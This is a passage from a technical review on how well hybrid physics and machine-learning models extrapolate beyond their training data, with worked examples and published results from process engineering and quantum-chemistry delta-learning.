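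Stronger assumptions about the target function allow guarantees further from the training data. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives guarantees for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their exact values on any interval determine them everywhere. The guarantees depend on where the new inputs lie, but not on how often each occurs. The paper also cites growing evidence that trained networks often predict well further from their data than the older, more pessimistic theory implies. In the worked example, a holomorphic residual equal to $-0.3x^2$ between 0 and 2 would equal it everywhere, which rules out the version that vanishes. But holomorphy is an assumption about the missing physics. Effects that stop at a threshold or reach a limit do not satisfy it, and a few noisy measurements are not enough to tell whether it holds.

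### When a network estimates the physical parameters

Some hybrids fail outside their training range even though the physics and the correction are both still valid there. In *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation*, Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2022) studied hybrids that predict many versions of a system, such as pendulums of different lengths. A network called the encoder estimates each version's physical parameters from a short recording. The physics and a learned correction then predict what happens next. For the pendulum, the physics is the frictionless equation with an unknown natural frequency, and the correction accounts for friction.

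The hybrids were trained on simulated pendulums with frequencies between 1.5 and 3.1 and tested on frequencies between 0.5 and 1.5. The pendulum equation holds equally well in both ranges, but the encoder had not been trained on such slow swings and gave the equation the wrong frequency. Two other simulated systems, an electrical circuit and a pair of reacting and diffusing chemicals, failed in the same way. The table gives the natural logarithm of the mean squared error for hybrids trained with APHYNITY, the method that looks for the smallest correction. An increase of 1 means the error is about 2.7 times as large.

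| System | Familiar parameters | New parameters | New parameters, after expert augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −2.7 | −0.9 | −3.3 |
| Electrical circuit | −6.3 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| Reaction and diffusion | −2.9 | 1.0 | −2.9 |

The new parameters made the pendulum's error about 6 times as large and the other two errors between 45 and 50 times as large. Wehenkel and colleagues did not report the errors of the physics models alone on these simulations, so it is unclear whether the hybrids had become worse than their baselines.

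The remedy, **expert augmentation**, uses the hybrid to generate more training data. After ordinary training, the engineer freezes the correction and chooses a wider range of physical parameters, for example frequencies from 0.5 to 3.5. For each real recording, the engineer keeps the estimated friction, draws a new frequency at random, and runs the physics and the correction together to produce an artificial recording. Because the new frequency is known, it can label the artificial recording. The engineer then retrains the encoder on both the real and artificial recordings.

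For the pendulum and the chemicals, this made the error on new parameters as low as the error on familiar ones, or lower. A second hybrid method, from Takeishi and Kalousis, improved by factors of about 7 and 80 for the same two systems. Neither method improved much for the circuit. Wehenkel and colleagues suggest that the circuit's parameters are hard to identify from the recordings, so the correction was never accurate enough to generate good examples.

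The method assumes that the correction remains valid for the new parameters, which the original data cannot confirm. The simulated pendulum was a favourable case because its friction depends on speed but not on natural frequency, and slower pendulums never move faster than those in the training set. The correction therefore received only angles and speeds covered by the training data. When the friction also exceeded its training range, augmentation still helped, but it helped less the further the friction was from that range.

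The assumption is false for the simple machine, whose friction loss is proportional to its efficiency. Suppose an engineer learns the correction on machines with an efficiency of 0.65, where the loss at $x = 4$ is 0.43, and then uses it to augment the data with artificial records for an efficiency of 0.90. At the same $x$, these records would have an output of 3.17 because the correction still subtracts 0.43, but a real machine with that efficiency loses 0.60 and produces 3.00. An encoder trained on the artificial records would therefore estimate the real machine's efficiency as 0.86 instead of 0.90.

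Wehenkel and colleagues also tried a real double pendulum, one arm hanging from another, filmed in 21 runs of about 40 seconds. They trained on the last 16 seconds of each run, when friction had slowed the arms, and tested on the faster first 12 seconds. The augmented APHYNITY hybrid predicted the angles over 200 milliseconds better than either the frictionless equations or a purely learned model, for both slow and fast motion. This is direct evidence that a hybrid can beat its baseline outside its training range, although it comes from three training runs and very short forecasts. The researchers also chose the range of artificial starting speeds from a plot that included the test data, which an engineer facing unknown conditions would not have.

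## Where the correction sits in the model, with evidence from process engineering

An engineer can sometimes avoid having to extrapolate a learned correction by keeping its inputs within their training range. In process engineering this usually means putting the learned part inside the equations instead of on their output. *Strategy for dynamic process modeling based on neural networks in macroscopic balances* (Van Can, Hellinga and colleagues, 1996) argues for this placement. Models of chemical and biochemical plants start from balances, in which the amount of a substance in a vessel changes by what flows in, minus what flows out, minus what reacts. Engineers tend to know the flows well and the reaction rate badly. If a network supplies only the rate, the training data have to cover only that rate's inputs and outputs, and the engineer can rely on the known terms for extrapolation.

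### A tank at a new feed rate

Suppose a stirred tank receives a solution of substance A and overflows at the same rate. Its balance is

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = D\,(c_f - c) - r(c)$$

where $c$ is the concentration in the tank, $c_f$ the concentration of the feed, $D$ the feed rate in tank volumes per hour, and $r$ the reaction rate. Let the true rate be $6c/(2+c)$ grams per litre per hour, which levels off at high concentrations, while the textbook model uses $2c$. In every training run the feed contains 10 grams per litre and the tank starts full of it. The feed rates lie between 0.22 and 0.67, and the concentration falls from 10 to a steady value between 1 and 4.

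Rearranging the balance gives the rate at each moment as $r = D(c_f - c) - dc/dt$, so these runs give the rate at every concentration from 1 to 10. The engineer then raises the feed rate to 2.4, and the tank settles at 8 grams per litre. Every training run passed through that concentration, so a network that learned the rate well gives the right answer.

An additive correction to the textbook model's steady concentration takes the feed rate as its input. Within the data, the residual grows from zero at the lowest feed rate to 1.5 at the highest. A feed rate of 2.4 is more than three times the highest in the data, and predictions that far outside the data depend on which learner fits the correction.

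| Model | Predicted steady concentration at a feed rate of 2.4 |
|---|---|
| Truth | 8.0 |
| Textbook model alone | 5.5 |
| Additive correction that stays at its last value | 7.0 |
| Additive correction that continues in a straight line | 12.5 |
| Learned rate inside the balance | 8.0 |

The straight-line correction does worse than no correction, and its answer is impossible, because the tank cannot be more concentrated than its feed.

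An additive correction would extrapolate to the new feed rate just as well if it were inside the balance, for example if the engineer kept the textbook rate and added a learned term to it, as $-2c + g(c)$. But a network inside the balance would lose its advantage if it also took the feed rate as an input, since that input would leave the training range.

A drawback of learning a rate is that computing rates of change from concentrations amplifies measurement noise. Schweidtmann and colleagues warn that a hybrid model of this kind can fit the measured concentrations adequately and still get their rates of change completely wrong.

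### What the balance covers and what it does not

A new feed rate, tank volume or feed concentration changes terms that the engineer wrote down, so the hybrid can follow it for as long as the balance holds and the tank stays at familiar concentrations. The same applies to a new pattern in time. If every training run used a constant feed and the plant now pulses it, a computer can still solve the balance step by step, because the rate depends only on the concentration at that moment. (This would fail for cells that take hours to adapt to a change, since their rate also depends on the past.)

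The balance offers only partial protection when the learned term itself has to extrapolate. A feed of 30 grams per litre could push the concentration in the tank above 10, where no run measured the rate. A warmer tank would change the rate itself, and this network has no temperature input. In both cases, the predicted concentration still cannot rise above that of the feed, as long as the network's rate is not negative.

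In *Understanding and applying the extrapolation properties of serial gray-box models*, Van Can, Te Braake and colleagues (1998) worked out which part of a serial hybrid each type of extrapolation depends on, and applied the method to real data on how acidity affects the enzymatic conversion of penicillin G. The clearest test of extrapolation to a new time pattern is in *An efficient model development strategy for bioprocesses based on neural networks* (Van Can, 1999), which trained models on batches of the same reaction that each ran at a constant temperature, then used them to predict batches in which the temperature varied. The serial hybrid was reliable for concentrations of 10 to 100 millimoles per litre and temperatures of about 25 to 62 °C. A purely learned model was not, and a more physical model became reliable only after the researchers built more knowledge into it.

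The 1996 experiments, on a real pressure vessel, also included a parallel hybrid. Van Can and colleagues found that it extrapolated poorly and that a pure network needed much more data than the serial hybrid.

A recent simulation shows how large the gain can be when the equations are right. *Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* (Almanasreh, Mitsos and Cramer, 2026) models a reactor that links small molecules of methyl methacrylate into long chains. The reaction rate depends on the concentration of radicals, the reactive chain ends, which is hard to specify. A network learned this concentration, and mass balances supplied the rest of the model. With noisy data and unfamiliar operating conditions, the hybrid's typical error was 0.013, against 0.31 and 0.68 for two purely learned models. But the simulator that produced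 the data used the same balances as the hybrid, so the hybrid's physics did not have the errors it would usually have in a real plant. The comparison also did not include a parallel hybrid.

In *Structured hybrid modelling*, Schuppert makes a more general claim about models that connect several physical and learned parts in a network. He argues that if the connections match the real structure of the process, how far the model extrapolates depends only on the complexity of the learned parts. The claim depends heavily on that condition, and as the river models showed, a good fit does not establish that the condition holds.

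Learning a single rate makes it easy for the engineer to check whether its few inputs are still within the range of the training data. The standard hybrid designs listed in *From Hybrid Mechanistic–Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Samadi and Schuppert, 2026) include rules that adjust the learned part when its inputs fall outside the training data. For a classifier built from small truth tables, Samadi and Schuppert calculate part of the model's uncertainty before any unfamiliar input arrives, using the table rows that the training data covered.

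### A centrifuge trained on a narrow range of speeds

A decanter centrifuge spins a suspension in a drum so the solid particles settle against the wall. A screw pushes the sediment out, and the clarified liquid leaves at the other end. In *Enhancing decanter centrifuge process design with data-driven material parameters in multi-compartment modeling*, Zhai, Ehret and colleagues took 238 measurements on a laboratory machine with three materials (limestone, PVC and milk calcium). They compared a physics model, a pure network, a parallel hybrid and a serial hybrid.

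The physics model divides the drum into linked compartments and calculates how fast particles settle and how densely they pack. In the serial hybrid, the network supplies a correction factor for the settling speed and a parameter for the extra packing that the screw causes. Nobody can measure either value in the machine, so the researchers first searched for the values that made the physics model match each measurement and then trained the network to predict them.

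When the researchers split the measurements at random, the pure network and both hybrids predicted about equally well, and all three were much more accurate than the physics alone. They then trained the models on 101 measurements from a narrow band of centrifugal force, 178 to 280 times gravity for limestone and 547 to 906 for the other materials. They tested the models on the remaining measurements, which ranged from 11 to 1,353 times gravity.

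For the solids left in the clarified liquid, the serial hybrid's error stayed close to its error with random splits. The pure network did much worse and sometimes predicted a negative solids content. The parallel hybrid's error fell between the two. For milk calcium, the parallel hybrid predicted that the liquid's solids content would rise as the force increased above 800 times gravity, contrary to theory. Its predictions were also too low at very low forces, where almost nothing settles and the liquid should leave with nearly the solids content of the feed.

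This result supports the serial form, though not quite for van Can's reason. The network in the serial hybrid also took the centrifugal force as an input, so its inputs left the training range just as the other networks' did. The physics downstream of the network protected the prediction. The settling speed is proportional to the centrifugal force multiplied by the network's factor, so as the force approaches zero, settling stops for any factor of reasonable size and the liquid comes out as it went in, whereas an additive correction could still change the prediction.

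The models differed less in their predictions for the sediment, whose solids content follows a simpler trend. All their errors grew there, largely because of a few hard-to-collect limestone samples at 11 times gravity. Zhai and colleagues did not test the physics model alone on the withheld measurements. Its error over the whole data set was well above the serial hybrid's error for the liquid, so the hybrid was probably more accurate than the physics model outside the training range too.

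### Seven batches from a crystalliser

Even when the learned part sits inside the balances, modellers must choose how flexible to make it. In *Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes*, Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues (2026) studied this choice on a pilot-scale vessel that boils water off a citric acid solution until crystals form. One equation gives the evaporation rate and another gives the temperature. They had records of only seven batches, which differed in starting conditions, steam pressure and operator actions. They trained each model on six batches and tested whether it could predict the whole of the seventh from its starting state, holding out each batch in turn.

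The two correction models multiply the physical terms for evaporation and heating by a learned factor, which is a linear function of temperature and water content in one model and a small network in the other. A third model replaces these terms with a network. A fourth, called feature learning, keeps the equations but uses learned polynomials for how vapour pressure depends on temperature and how the steam's temperature depends on its pressure. The loss in the table combines errors in mass and temperature and is multiplied by 100. The last column gives its standard deviation across the test batches.

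| Model | Training loss | Loss on withheld batches | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics alone | 2.77 | 3.32 | 1.01 |
| Linear correction | 1.85 | 1.88 | 0.61 |
| Neural correction | 1.79 | 2.27 | 1.96 |
| Network in place of the terms | 1.20 | 2.91 | 2.77 |
| Learned polynomials inside the terms | 2.33 | 13.4 | 2.49 |

The linear and neural corrections fitted the training batches almost equally well, but the linear one did better on new batches. The difference between their averages is not firm evidence, given only seven batches and so much spread. The spread may matter more to an operator, because the neural correction was sometimes good and sometimes far off, while the linear one stayed closer to its average. The model that replaced the physical terms with a network fitted the training batches best, but it lost most of its lead over the physics model on new batches.

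The results with learned polynomials are a reason not to rely too heavily on the serial form. The polynomials were embedded deep in the physics and had fewer degrees of freedom than a typical network, but they produced a loss four times that of the physics alone. Villumsen and colleagues attribute this to small fitting errors that the nonlinear equations amplified outside the training data. Evaporation also depends on the difference between the vapour pressure and the vessel pressure, so a modest error in the learned pressure can cause a large error in the evaporation rate. When they kept the evaporation equation unchanged and learned only the heat input, the results were about as good as with the neural corrections.

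Even the best hybrid brought only a small practical gain. Its typical error in predicting when crystals would appear was 6.7 minutes, compared with 8.6 minutes for the physics alone. The crystals appeared 45 to 90 minutes after the start of the prediction.

### When an output correction does better

*Hybrid Modeling for Extrapolation and Transfer Learning in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Sansana, Rendall and colleagues, 2023) also found serial hybrids preferable for extrapolation. In its simulations of a biodiesel plant, hybrids consistently beat both simplified physics and a range of purely learned models. However, serial hybrids are not preferable in every case.

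Oil companies often estimate the flow from a well, rather than measure it, from the pressures on either side of a valve, the temperature, the valve setting and the mix of oil, gas and water. Hotvedt, Grimstad and colleagues, in *When is gray-box modeling advantageous for virtual flow metering?*, simulated such a well and trained models on data from earlier in its life to predict its flow later on. In their simple physics model, the valve's open area grew in proportion to its setting, but in the simulator each equal step in the setting increased the area by the same percentage.

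The serial hybrid multiplied the assumed area by a network's output, and the parallel hybrid added a network's output to the predicted flow. In one scenario, the reservoir pressure fell and the operators gradually opened the valve to compensate. In the other, the valve stayed fully open while the share of gas rose. The table gives the mean absolute error on the later data.

| Model | Falling pressure, valve opening | Rising gas share, valve fully open |
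|---|---|---|
| Simple physics alone | 24.7 | 1.6 |
| Serial hybrid | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Parallel hybrid | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| Network alone | 2.8 | 12.7 |

The parallel hybrid performed best in the first scenario, and even the pure network did better than the serial hybrid. Hotvedt and colleagues had expected the serial hybrid to do best because it targets the exact flaw in the physics. The serial network's inputs may partly explain its poor result. The area of a valve depends only on its setting, but this network took in all six measurements, including a pressure that kept falling below its training range. It therefore lacked the property that van Can's argument relies on. Restricting its inputs to the valve setting would have helped only partly, since the later settings were also wider than any in the training data.

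With the valve fully open, the shape of the area function hardly mattered, because the physics model's calibration factor could already rescale a fixed area. The physics model left little to correct, and on its own it predicted the later flows better than either hybrid. Both networks added error, the parallel one far more than the serial one.

A parallel correction is preferable when the fixed equations are wrong in a way that no value of the learned term can repair. In the tank example, suppose the feed contains 9 grams per litre instead of 10. At a feed rate of 2.4, the tank settles at 7.1, but the balance predicts 8.0 even if the network returns the true reaction rate. Training could also push the network towards a false rate that offsets the error, much as it distorted the river models. A parallel correction to the output can remove such an error, but it is reliable only at the feed rates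 in the data.

It is also the only option when the baseline is a closed program whose equations the engineer cannot change. It can still extrapolate when its own inputs stay in range, as in Schweidtmann and colleagues' example of a correction that uses the spectrum of light from a sample. For hybrids in general, they advise starting with only the equations one is certain of, then adding knowledge and checking each time whether the predictions improve.

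### Withholding whole regimes

A random split gives most test points close neighbours in the training set, so it mainly tests interpolation. In the centrifuge study, Zhai and colleagues found no difference between the serial hybrid, the parallel hybrid and the pure network on a random split, and differences appeared only in their further tests. Similarly, when Hotvedt and colleagues drew the well's operating conditions at random, the network and both hybrids had negligible errors with more than about 80 observations. After they split the record by time instead, one hybrid was almost three times as accurate as the other when the gas share rose.

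The engineer should also withhold whole batches when choosing a model, before the final test. Villumsen and colleagues set one batch aside for testing, then withheld each of the remaining six in turn to choose the network's size and regularisation strength. If the test batch had influenced those choices, its score would have been too optimistic. They add that ordinary cross-validation is adequate when future batches will resemble past ones.

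Hotvedt and colleagues held out the 600 most recent training observations to compare models. An engineer choosing by performance on these observations would have correctly picked the parallel hybrid for the falling-pressure scenario. For the other scenario, the engineer would have correctly picked the simple physics model without a correction, provided it was included in the comparison.

Withholding a regime also shrinks the training set, which can exaggerate the error due to extrapolation. Zhai and colleagues trained on about 190 measurements each time with random splits, but on only 101 with the narrow band. Training on 101 measurements drawn at random from the full range would have shown how much of the extra error came from having less data. The test also covers only the kind of change the engineer chose to withhold. The serial centrifuge model passed at new speeds with three known materials,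 but this is little evidence that it would work for a fourth, whose particles might settle and pack differently at every speed.

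## Corrections to approximate quantum chemistry on unfamiliar molecules

Chemists usually add a learned correction to the output of a physics model. This arrangement extrapolated worse in most of the process-engineering tests, but the chemists' physics models are far more complete than a reactor balance. An approximate quantum calculation works out how a molecule's electrons are distributed, and it gives usable answers for a very wide range of molecules. A hybrid may still give usable answers outside its training range, or the correction may spoil them.

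### How delta-learning works

The energy of a molecule depends on where its atoms are, and the slope of the energy with respect to an atom's position gives the force on that atom. Chemists need both to predict shapes, reactions and motion. **Delta-learning**, their name for the parallel hybrid, approximates an accurate energy as

$$E_{\text{high}}(R) \approx E_{\text{low}}(R) + g(R;\varphi)$$

Here $R$ lists the elements and positions of the atoms, $E_{\text{low}}$ is the energy from a fast quantum method, and $g$ is the correction, trained on the difference between the two methods. The force is the sum of the forces from $E_{\text{low}}$ and $g$.

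According to *Neural network potentials for chemistry*, the reason for the split is that most of the effort in an accurate calculation goes into a tiny part of the total energy. Many baselines are semi-empirical methods, which replace the slowest parts of the quantum equations with fitted formulas. In an early example in *Recent advances in machine learning and coarse-grained potentials for biomolecular simulations*, a learned correction raised the accuracy of one such method, PM7, to that of a much slower one for molecules with the formula C₇H₁₀O₂. Arantes and Řezáč (2025), in *Benchmark of Approximate Quantum Chemical and Machine Learning Potentials*, timed a simulation of a proton moving inside an enzyme. On one processor core, simulating a picosecond took 200 seconds with the semi-empirical method PM6, 250 with a learned correction added, and more than 100,000 with density functional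 theory (DFT), the usual method of intermediate speed and a common target for corrections.

The alternative is direct learning, in which a network predicts the whole energy. Most such networks describe each atom by its neighbours within a cutoff of about 5 ångström (an ångström is roughly the length of a chemical bond) and add up the atoms' contributions. They may therefore be accurate on a large molecule built from familiar neighbourhoods. They are less reliable on molecules with unfamiliar chemical groups. Stretched bonds also cause errors, because training structures mostly come from molecules vibrating around their resting shapes. If two molecules are further apart than the cutoff, the network's inputs do not include the distance between them, so more training data would not help.

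### A hydrogen molecule with the bond length left out

XACS's *Delta-learning*, a tutorial from an online computational chemistry platform, includes an exercise with one input, the distance between the two atoms of a hydrogen molecule. The baseline is a Hartree–Fock calculation, which treats each electron as moving in the average field of the others and here uses a very small set of functions to describe the electrons. The target is a nearly exact calculation. Students train a correction on distances of 0.8 ångström or more, then predict the energy at distances from 0.5 to 5 ångström. The true bond length, where the energy is lowest, is 0.74 ångström, just below the training range.

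A model trained directly on the accurate energies can miss this minimum, but the hybrid usually puts the main features of the curve in roughly the right place. The exercise suits the hybrid because the baseline already has a minimum, at 0.71 ångström, and its error varies much less than the true energy does. In standard values for the two methods, the true energy varies by about 44 kcal/mol between 0.5 and 0.8 ångström (chemists usually count an error of 1 kcal/mol as accurate), while the baseline's error stays between about 34 and 39 kcal/mol.

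The tutorial calls the baseline a "fail-safe" to which predictions fall back where data are sparse. This is true only of learners whose correction returns to zero outside the data, and even then the return can cause errors, because a changing correction adds a force. Suppose the correction shrank linearly from −39 kcal/mol at 0.8 ångström to zero at 0.5. From 0.80 to 0.71 ångström, this would raise the energy by about 12 kcal/mol while the baseline falls by only 4, so the minimum would move to 0.8, the edge of the data. A correction that kept its last value would do much better here, since a constant error in the energy does not affect the forces.

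### Forces beyond the network's cutoff

A baseline has the clearest advantage at long distances. In a vacuum, opposite unit charges $r$ ångström apart have an interaction energy of about $-332/r$ kcal/mol, which is −33 at 10 ångström and −22 at 15. A network with a 5-ångström cutoff predicts no change between those distances. A semi-empirical baseline includes the attraction because it calculates the charges and the electrostatic interaction between them.

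Tu and Rowley (2026), in *Δ-learning for transferable machine learning interatomic potentials*, measured this effect with a baseline called DFTB3, a semi-empirical simplification of DFT. They trained one network to correct DFTB3 towards a DFT target and another to predict the target directly. On withheld structures the average error was 0.82 kcal/mol for the hybrid and 2.01 for the direct network. For interactions beyond the cutoff, the baseline's electrostatics reduced the error from 0.098 to 0.019. The hybrid also avoided the direct network's catastrophic errors on difficult structures, and it was significantly more accurate for transition states in which a proton passes from one molecule to another. (A transition state is the highest-energy arrangement on the way through a reaction, so it has partly broken bonds.)

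The absolute gain at long range is small in that test, but it grows with the size of the system. *PM6-ML* (Nováček and Řezáč, 2025) trained the same type of network on the same data from small molecules, once alone and once as a correction to PM6. On models of drug-like molecules bound to proteins, with 283 to 584 atoms, the typical error in the binding energy was 52 kcal/mol for the network alone and 4.78 kcal/mol for PM6 with the correction. The table shows the paper's root-mean-square errors on other tests, in kcal/mol. Conformers are different shapes of the same molecule.

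| Method | Small pairs of molecules | Large complexes | Conformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM6 alone | 3.66 | 17.94 | 3.45 |
| Network alone | 1.96 | 17.06 | 1.05 |
| PM6 with learned correction | 0.90 | 4.42 | 0.77 |
| PM6 with hand-written corrections | 2.80 | 4.47 | 4.04 |
| GFN2-xTB, another semi-empirical method | 1.96 | 2.71 | 2.00 |

The network alone already predicted conformer energies well, since these depend largely on a few atoms around each bond, and the baseline added little. On the large complexes, the network and PM6 were both poor, and the hybrid was about four times as accurate as either. The learned part may account for little of that improvement, because the hybrid also includes a standard formula for dispersion, the weak attraction between all molecules. PM6 with that formula and other hand-written terms did just as well as the hybrid. Nováček and Řezáč had also used the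 large complexes to choose the best of 40 training runs for the hybrid and the network alone, so the protein test is more reliable evidence.

Models that include long-range physics can also extrapolate poorly. AIMNet2, a learned potential with separate terms for electrostatics and dispersion, had errors of at most 1.5 kcal/mol on small fragments of the protein complexes but 43 kcal/mol on the whole complexes. Two older delta-learning models, AIQM1 and QD-π, had errors of 19.5 and 62.4 kcal/mol on one of the sets of large complexes, even though both have quantum baselines.

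### Reactions that the training data left out

Arantes and Řezáč tested several hybrids on proton transfers and also report each baseline's results alone. The training set for the PM6 correction contained no reactions. The next table gives average errors for eight reactions between neutral molecules, in kJ/mol (1 kcal is about 4.2 kJ). The last column gives the errors of the corresponding network without a baseline.

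| Baseline | Baseline alone | With learned correction | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM6 | 20.4 | 8.0 | 81.2 |
| ODM2* | 23.9 | 13.2 | 35.2 |
| GFN2-xTB | 16.1 | 16.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the network is four times worse than PM6 when used alone, yet it removes more than half of PM6's error when used as a correction. PM6 already accounts for much of what happens to the charges when a proton moves. This leaves the network to supply short-range adjustments, which it could learn from the hydrogen bonds in its training data.

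The correction raised GFN2-xTB's average error from 13.5 to 17.0 kJ/mol over the full set of 30 reactions, which includes charged molecules. GFN2-xTB was already accurate on these reactions, so even small errors in the correction could make its results worse.

Even the PM6 correction failed in some cases. It did not help with a reaction involving a type of hydrogen bond missing from its training data, and it did poorly with doubly charged phosphate, which is common in biology. For a reaction between water and methylguanidine, a strongly basic molecule, PM6 alone got the energy barrier about right but the product's energy wrong. The correction largely fixed the product's energy but made the barrier less accurate. The hybrid did not simply revert to uncorrected PM6 in any of these cases, because the network still returned a correction on structures it had no data for.

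A network can get some of the gain by taking the baseline's prediction as an input, without having its output added to that prediction. *Enhancing Activation Energy Predictions under Data Constraints Using Graph Neural Networks* reports that a network predicting reaction barriers had an average error of 6.16 kcal/mol. Adding the GFN2-xTB barrier as an input reduced the error to 3.97, and training the network on the difference between the GFN2-xTB barrier and the target barrier reduced it to 3.85. Most of the benefit therefore came from the information in the baseline's prediction, much as the river networks could use a storage model's output.

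### Larger molecules and cruder baselines

Medrano Sandonas, Puleva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing density functional tight-binding method for large organic molecules*, trained a correction on molecules with at most seven atoms other than hydrogen. Their baseline was the electronic part of DFTB3, and the network replaced DFTB3's simple formula for the repulsion between atoms. They then simulated three larger molecules for 100 picoseconds each and compared the forces during the simulations with those from DFT. The direct network in the table had an advantage because it was trained on pairs of molecules as well as single ones. Errors are in kcal/mol per ångström.

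| Molecule | Number of atoms | DFTB3 alone | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alanine dipeptide | 22 | 4.00 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Zaprinast | 33 | 4.71 | 2.16 | 1.06 |
| Ligand 2Q5k | 94 | 3.24 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

All three methods did worse on zaprinast than on a molecule nearly three times as large, so size was not the main difficulty. Zaprinast contains a nitrogen-rich ring that DFTB describes badly. The hybrid's error on zaprinast was still half the direct network's, so a baseline can help even on a molecule it describes badly.

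Pairs of separate molecules were harder. An earlier version of the correction, also trained only on single molecules, had an average error of 3.13 kcal/mol in the energy that holds a pair together, compared with 1.04 for ordinary DFTB3. The new version's error was 0.97, hardly better than ordinary DFTB3's, although its forces were about nine times as accurate.

Medrano Sandonas and colleagues also swapped DFTB3 for a cruder baseline that ignores how charge shifts between atoms. On molecules like those in training, the hybrid's error rose only from 0.023 to 0.026 kcal/mol per atom. On a set of molecular pairs, it rose from 0.85 to 30. On another set, where subtracting the energies of the separate molecules cancelled shared errors, it rose from 0.97 to 1.47 kcal/mol. The network could make up for the missing physics within familiar molecules but not between molecules, so testing only on familiar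 molecules would have missed the problem almost entirely.

Direct networks have improved but still have trouble with larger molecules. *Physics-Aligned Electronic Ground-State Learning Improves Generalization* (Eberhard, Kainz and colleagues, 2026) compared them with models that predict a description of the electrons, from which the equations of DFT then give the energy. On molecules up to four times larger than those in training, the best of these models had about a tenth of the direct networks' energy error, but direct networks trained on forces still predicted forces better. Some of these models learn a correction to an approximate description of the electrons, so they apply delta-learning before the energy is calculated. Their predictions can also be checked, because a correct description must be consistent with the DFT equations. On another set of large molecules, Eberhard and colleagues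 filtered out the extrapolation errors by rejecting the fewer than 0.4 per cent of predictions that failed this check.

### From water clusters to ice

The most accurate quantum methods often need too much computation to simulate a liquid or a crystal, so chemists train models on small clusters and hope that they carry over to the bulk material. For the same reason, chemists can rarely check the results against a reference simulation. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Atomistic Learning*, Gawkowski, Li and colleagues (2025) made this check possible by using one ready-made learned potential in place of the accurate method and another in place of the faster, approximate one. Both potentials are fast enough to simulate bulk ice, so the right answer was known. They trained models on clusters averaging 15 water molecules and ran them forward on bulk ice, which makes this a coupled test.

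They compared delta-learning with direct learning and with two ways of adapting a network already trained on data that takes little compute to produce. Fine-tuning continues training only on data that takes more compute, and joint training uses both kinds. The table gives approximate energy errors at constant volume with 1,000 clusters, in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom.

| Method | Trained on energies and forces | Trained on energies only |
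|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | below 1 | simulation unstable |
| Delta-learning | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | below 1 | 5 |
| Joint training | below 1 | 10 |

When forces were available, joint training was the best choice overall. It needed only 50 to 100 clusters and predicted the density of the ice to within 1 per cent. Delta-learning overfitted the clusters. Its simulations at constant pressure, a harder test because the ice can change volume, became unstable when Gawkowski and colleagues added more data.

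Expensive methods often supply energies without forces, and the ranking changed when the models were trained on energies alone. The direct networks' simulations were unstable at every training-set size, even though their energy error on recorded ice structures had fallen below 1 unit. Delta-learning had the smallest errors overall and gave stable simulations once it was trained on more than 100 clusters. But large force errors remained despite the stable runs and low energy errors. Forces are given by the slope of the energy, so an energy error that never exceeds 1 kcal/mol but oscillates once every 0.1 ångström produces force errors of up to 63 kcal/mol per ångström. A cluster of 15 water molecules also provides 135 force components but only one energy, so training on energies leaves the forces poorly determined. The hybrid made the bonds within each water molecule 0.003 ångström too long,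 enough to shift the molecule's vibrations noticeably.

At constant pressure, the density and spacing of the molecules still fell between the correct values and the baseline's, usually nearer the baseline's. When Gawkowski and colleagues raised the temperature from 100 kelvin, which the clusters represented, towards 300, the energy-trained hybrid stayed stable, but its density drifted further towards the baseline's. Direct networks trained with forces were excellent at 100 kelvin but became unstable at higher temperatures. The drift may be more dangerous for a chemist than the instability, because nothing in the simulation shows that the density is wrong.

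This baseline was a learned model with a limited cutoff, so it could not supply the long-range electrostatics that helped Tu and Rowley's hybrid. Gawkowski and colleagues confirmed the trends with real DFT calculations, but the study probably understates how much a quantum baseline can contribute. XACS gives a related warning about replacing a quantum baseline with a faster network trained to imitate it, because the network is not guaranteed to work wherever the original does.

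### When the baseline's own failure is inherited

A baseline is a safe fallback only if it is reasonably accurate outside the training data and the correction does not make it inaccurate there. Baselines often meet the first condition when atoms are very close together. *Multi-fidelity transfer learning for quantum chemical data* (Cui, Reuter and Margraf, 2025) compared a large pretrained network, MACE-OFF23, with a simple version of DFTB on small organic molecules, some of them badly distorted. Their overall energy errors were similar. The network was more accurate on many structures but made enormous errors on a few with broken bonds or atoms pressed together, which its training data had not included. DFTB made no such extreme errors, although its parameters came from inorganic solids.

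For tungsten, the result was the opposite. The same DFTB method gave poor energies and some very large errors on crystals with surfaces and defects, while a pretrained network for materials had no serious outliers. If a correction to DFTB faded to zero on an unfamiliar tungsten structure, the chemist would be left with DFTB, the worse of the two models. Cui and colleagues also found that a network can learn a baseline's errors even when the baseline isn't added to its output. When they pretrained networks on DFTB data and then fine-tuned them on a few accurate calculations, pretraining for too long made the final predictions worse.

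Breaking a bond is the classic case in which a corrected model can inherit its baseline's failure. The usual Hartree–Fock calculation for hydrogen makes both electrons share one orbital even after the atoms have separated. At 5 ångström its energy is about 250 kcal/mol too high, so it predicts that pulling the atoms that far apart takes roughly 325 kcal/mol, when the true figure is 109. The XACS exercise avoids this problem because its training data extend to 5 ångström. If the data stopped at 1 ångström, a correction that returned to zero beyond that distance would leave the full error, and one that kept its last value would remove only a small part of it.

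A chemist who knows about such a failure can change the baseline. *Machine-learning interatomic potentials achieving CCSD(T) accuracy for systems with extended covalent networks* (2025) uses GFN2-xTB as its baseline on the assumption that it already reproduces the main features of the energy, but switches to a version for unpaired electrons when calculating free atoms. For a less familiar failure, comparing the baseline alone with a few high-accuracy calculations on stretched or separated structures would show whether the baseline is reliable enough to use without the correction.

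## Climate models with learned parts in warmer climates

One of the main uses of climate models is to predict an Earth whose oceans are several degrees warmer, but climate scientists have no measurements of such an Earth. They therefore test hybrid models, which combine physics with learned parts, by warming the simulated climate and comparing the results with those of conventional models. Chemists, by contrast, can usually check a correction on an unfamiliar molecule by running a few calculations with a more accurate method.

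### What the equations solve and what the network supplies

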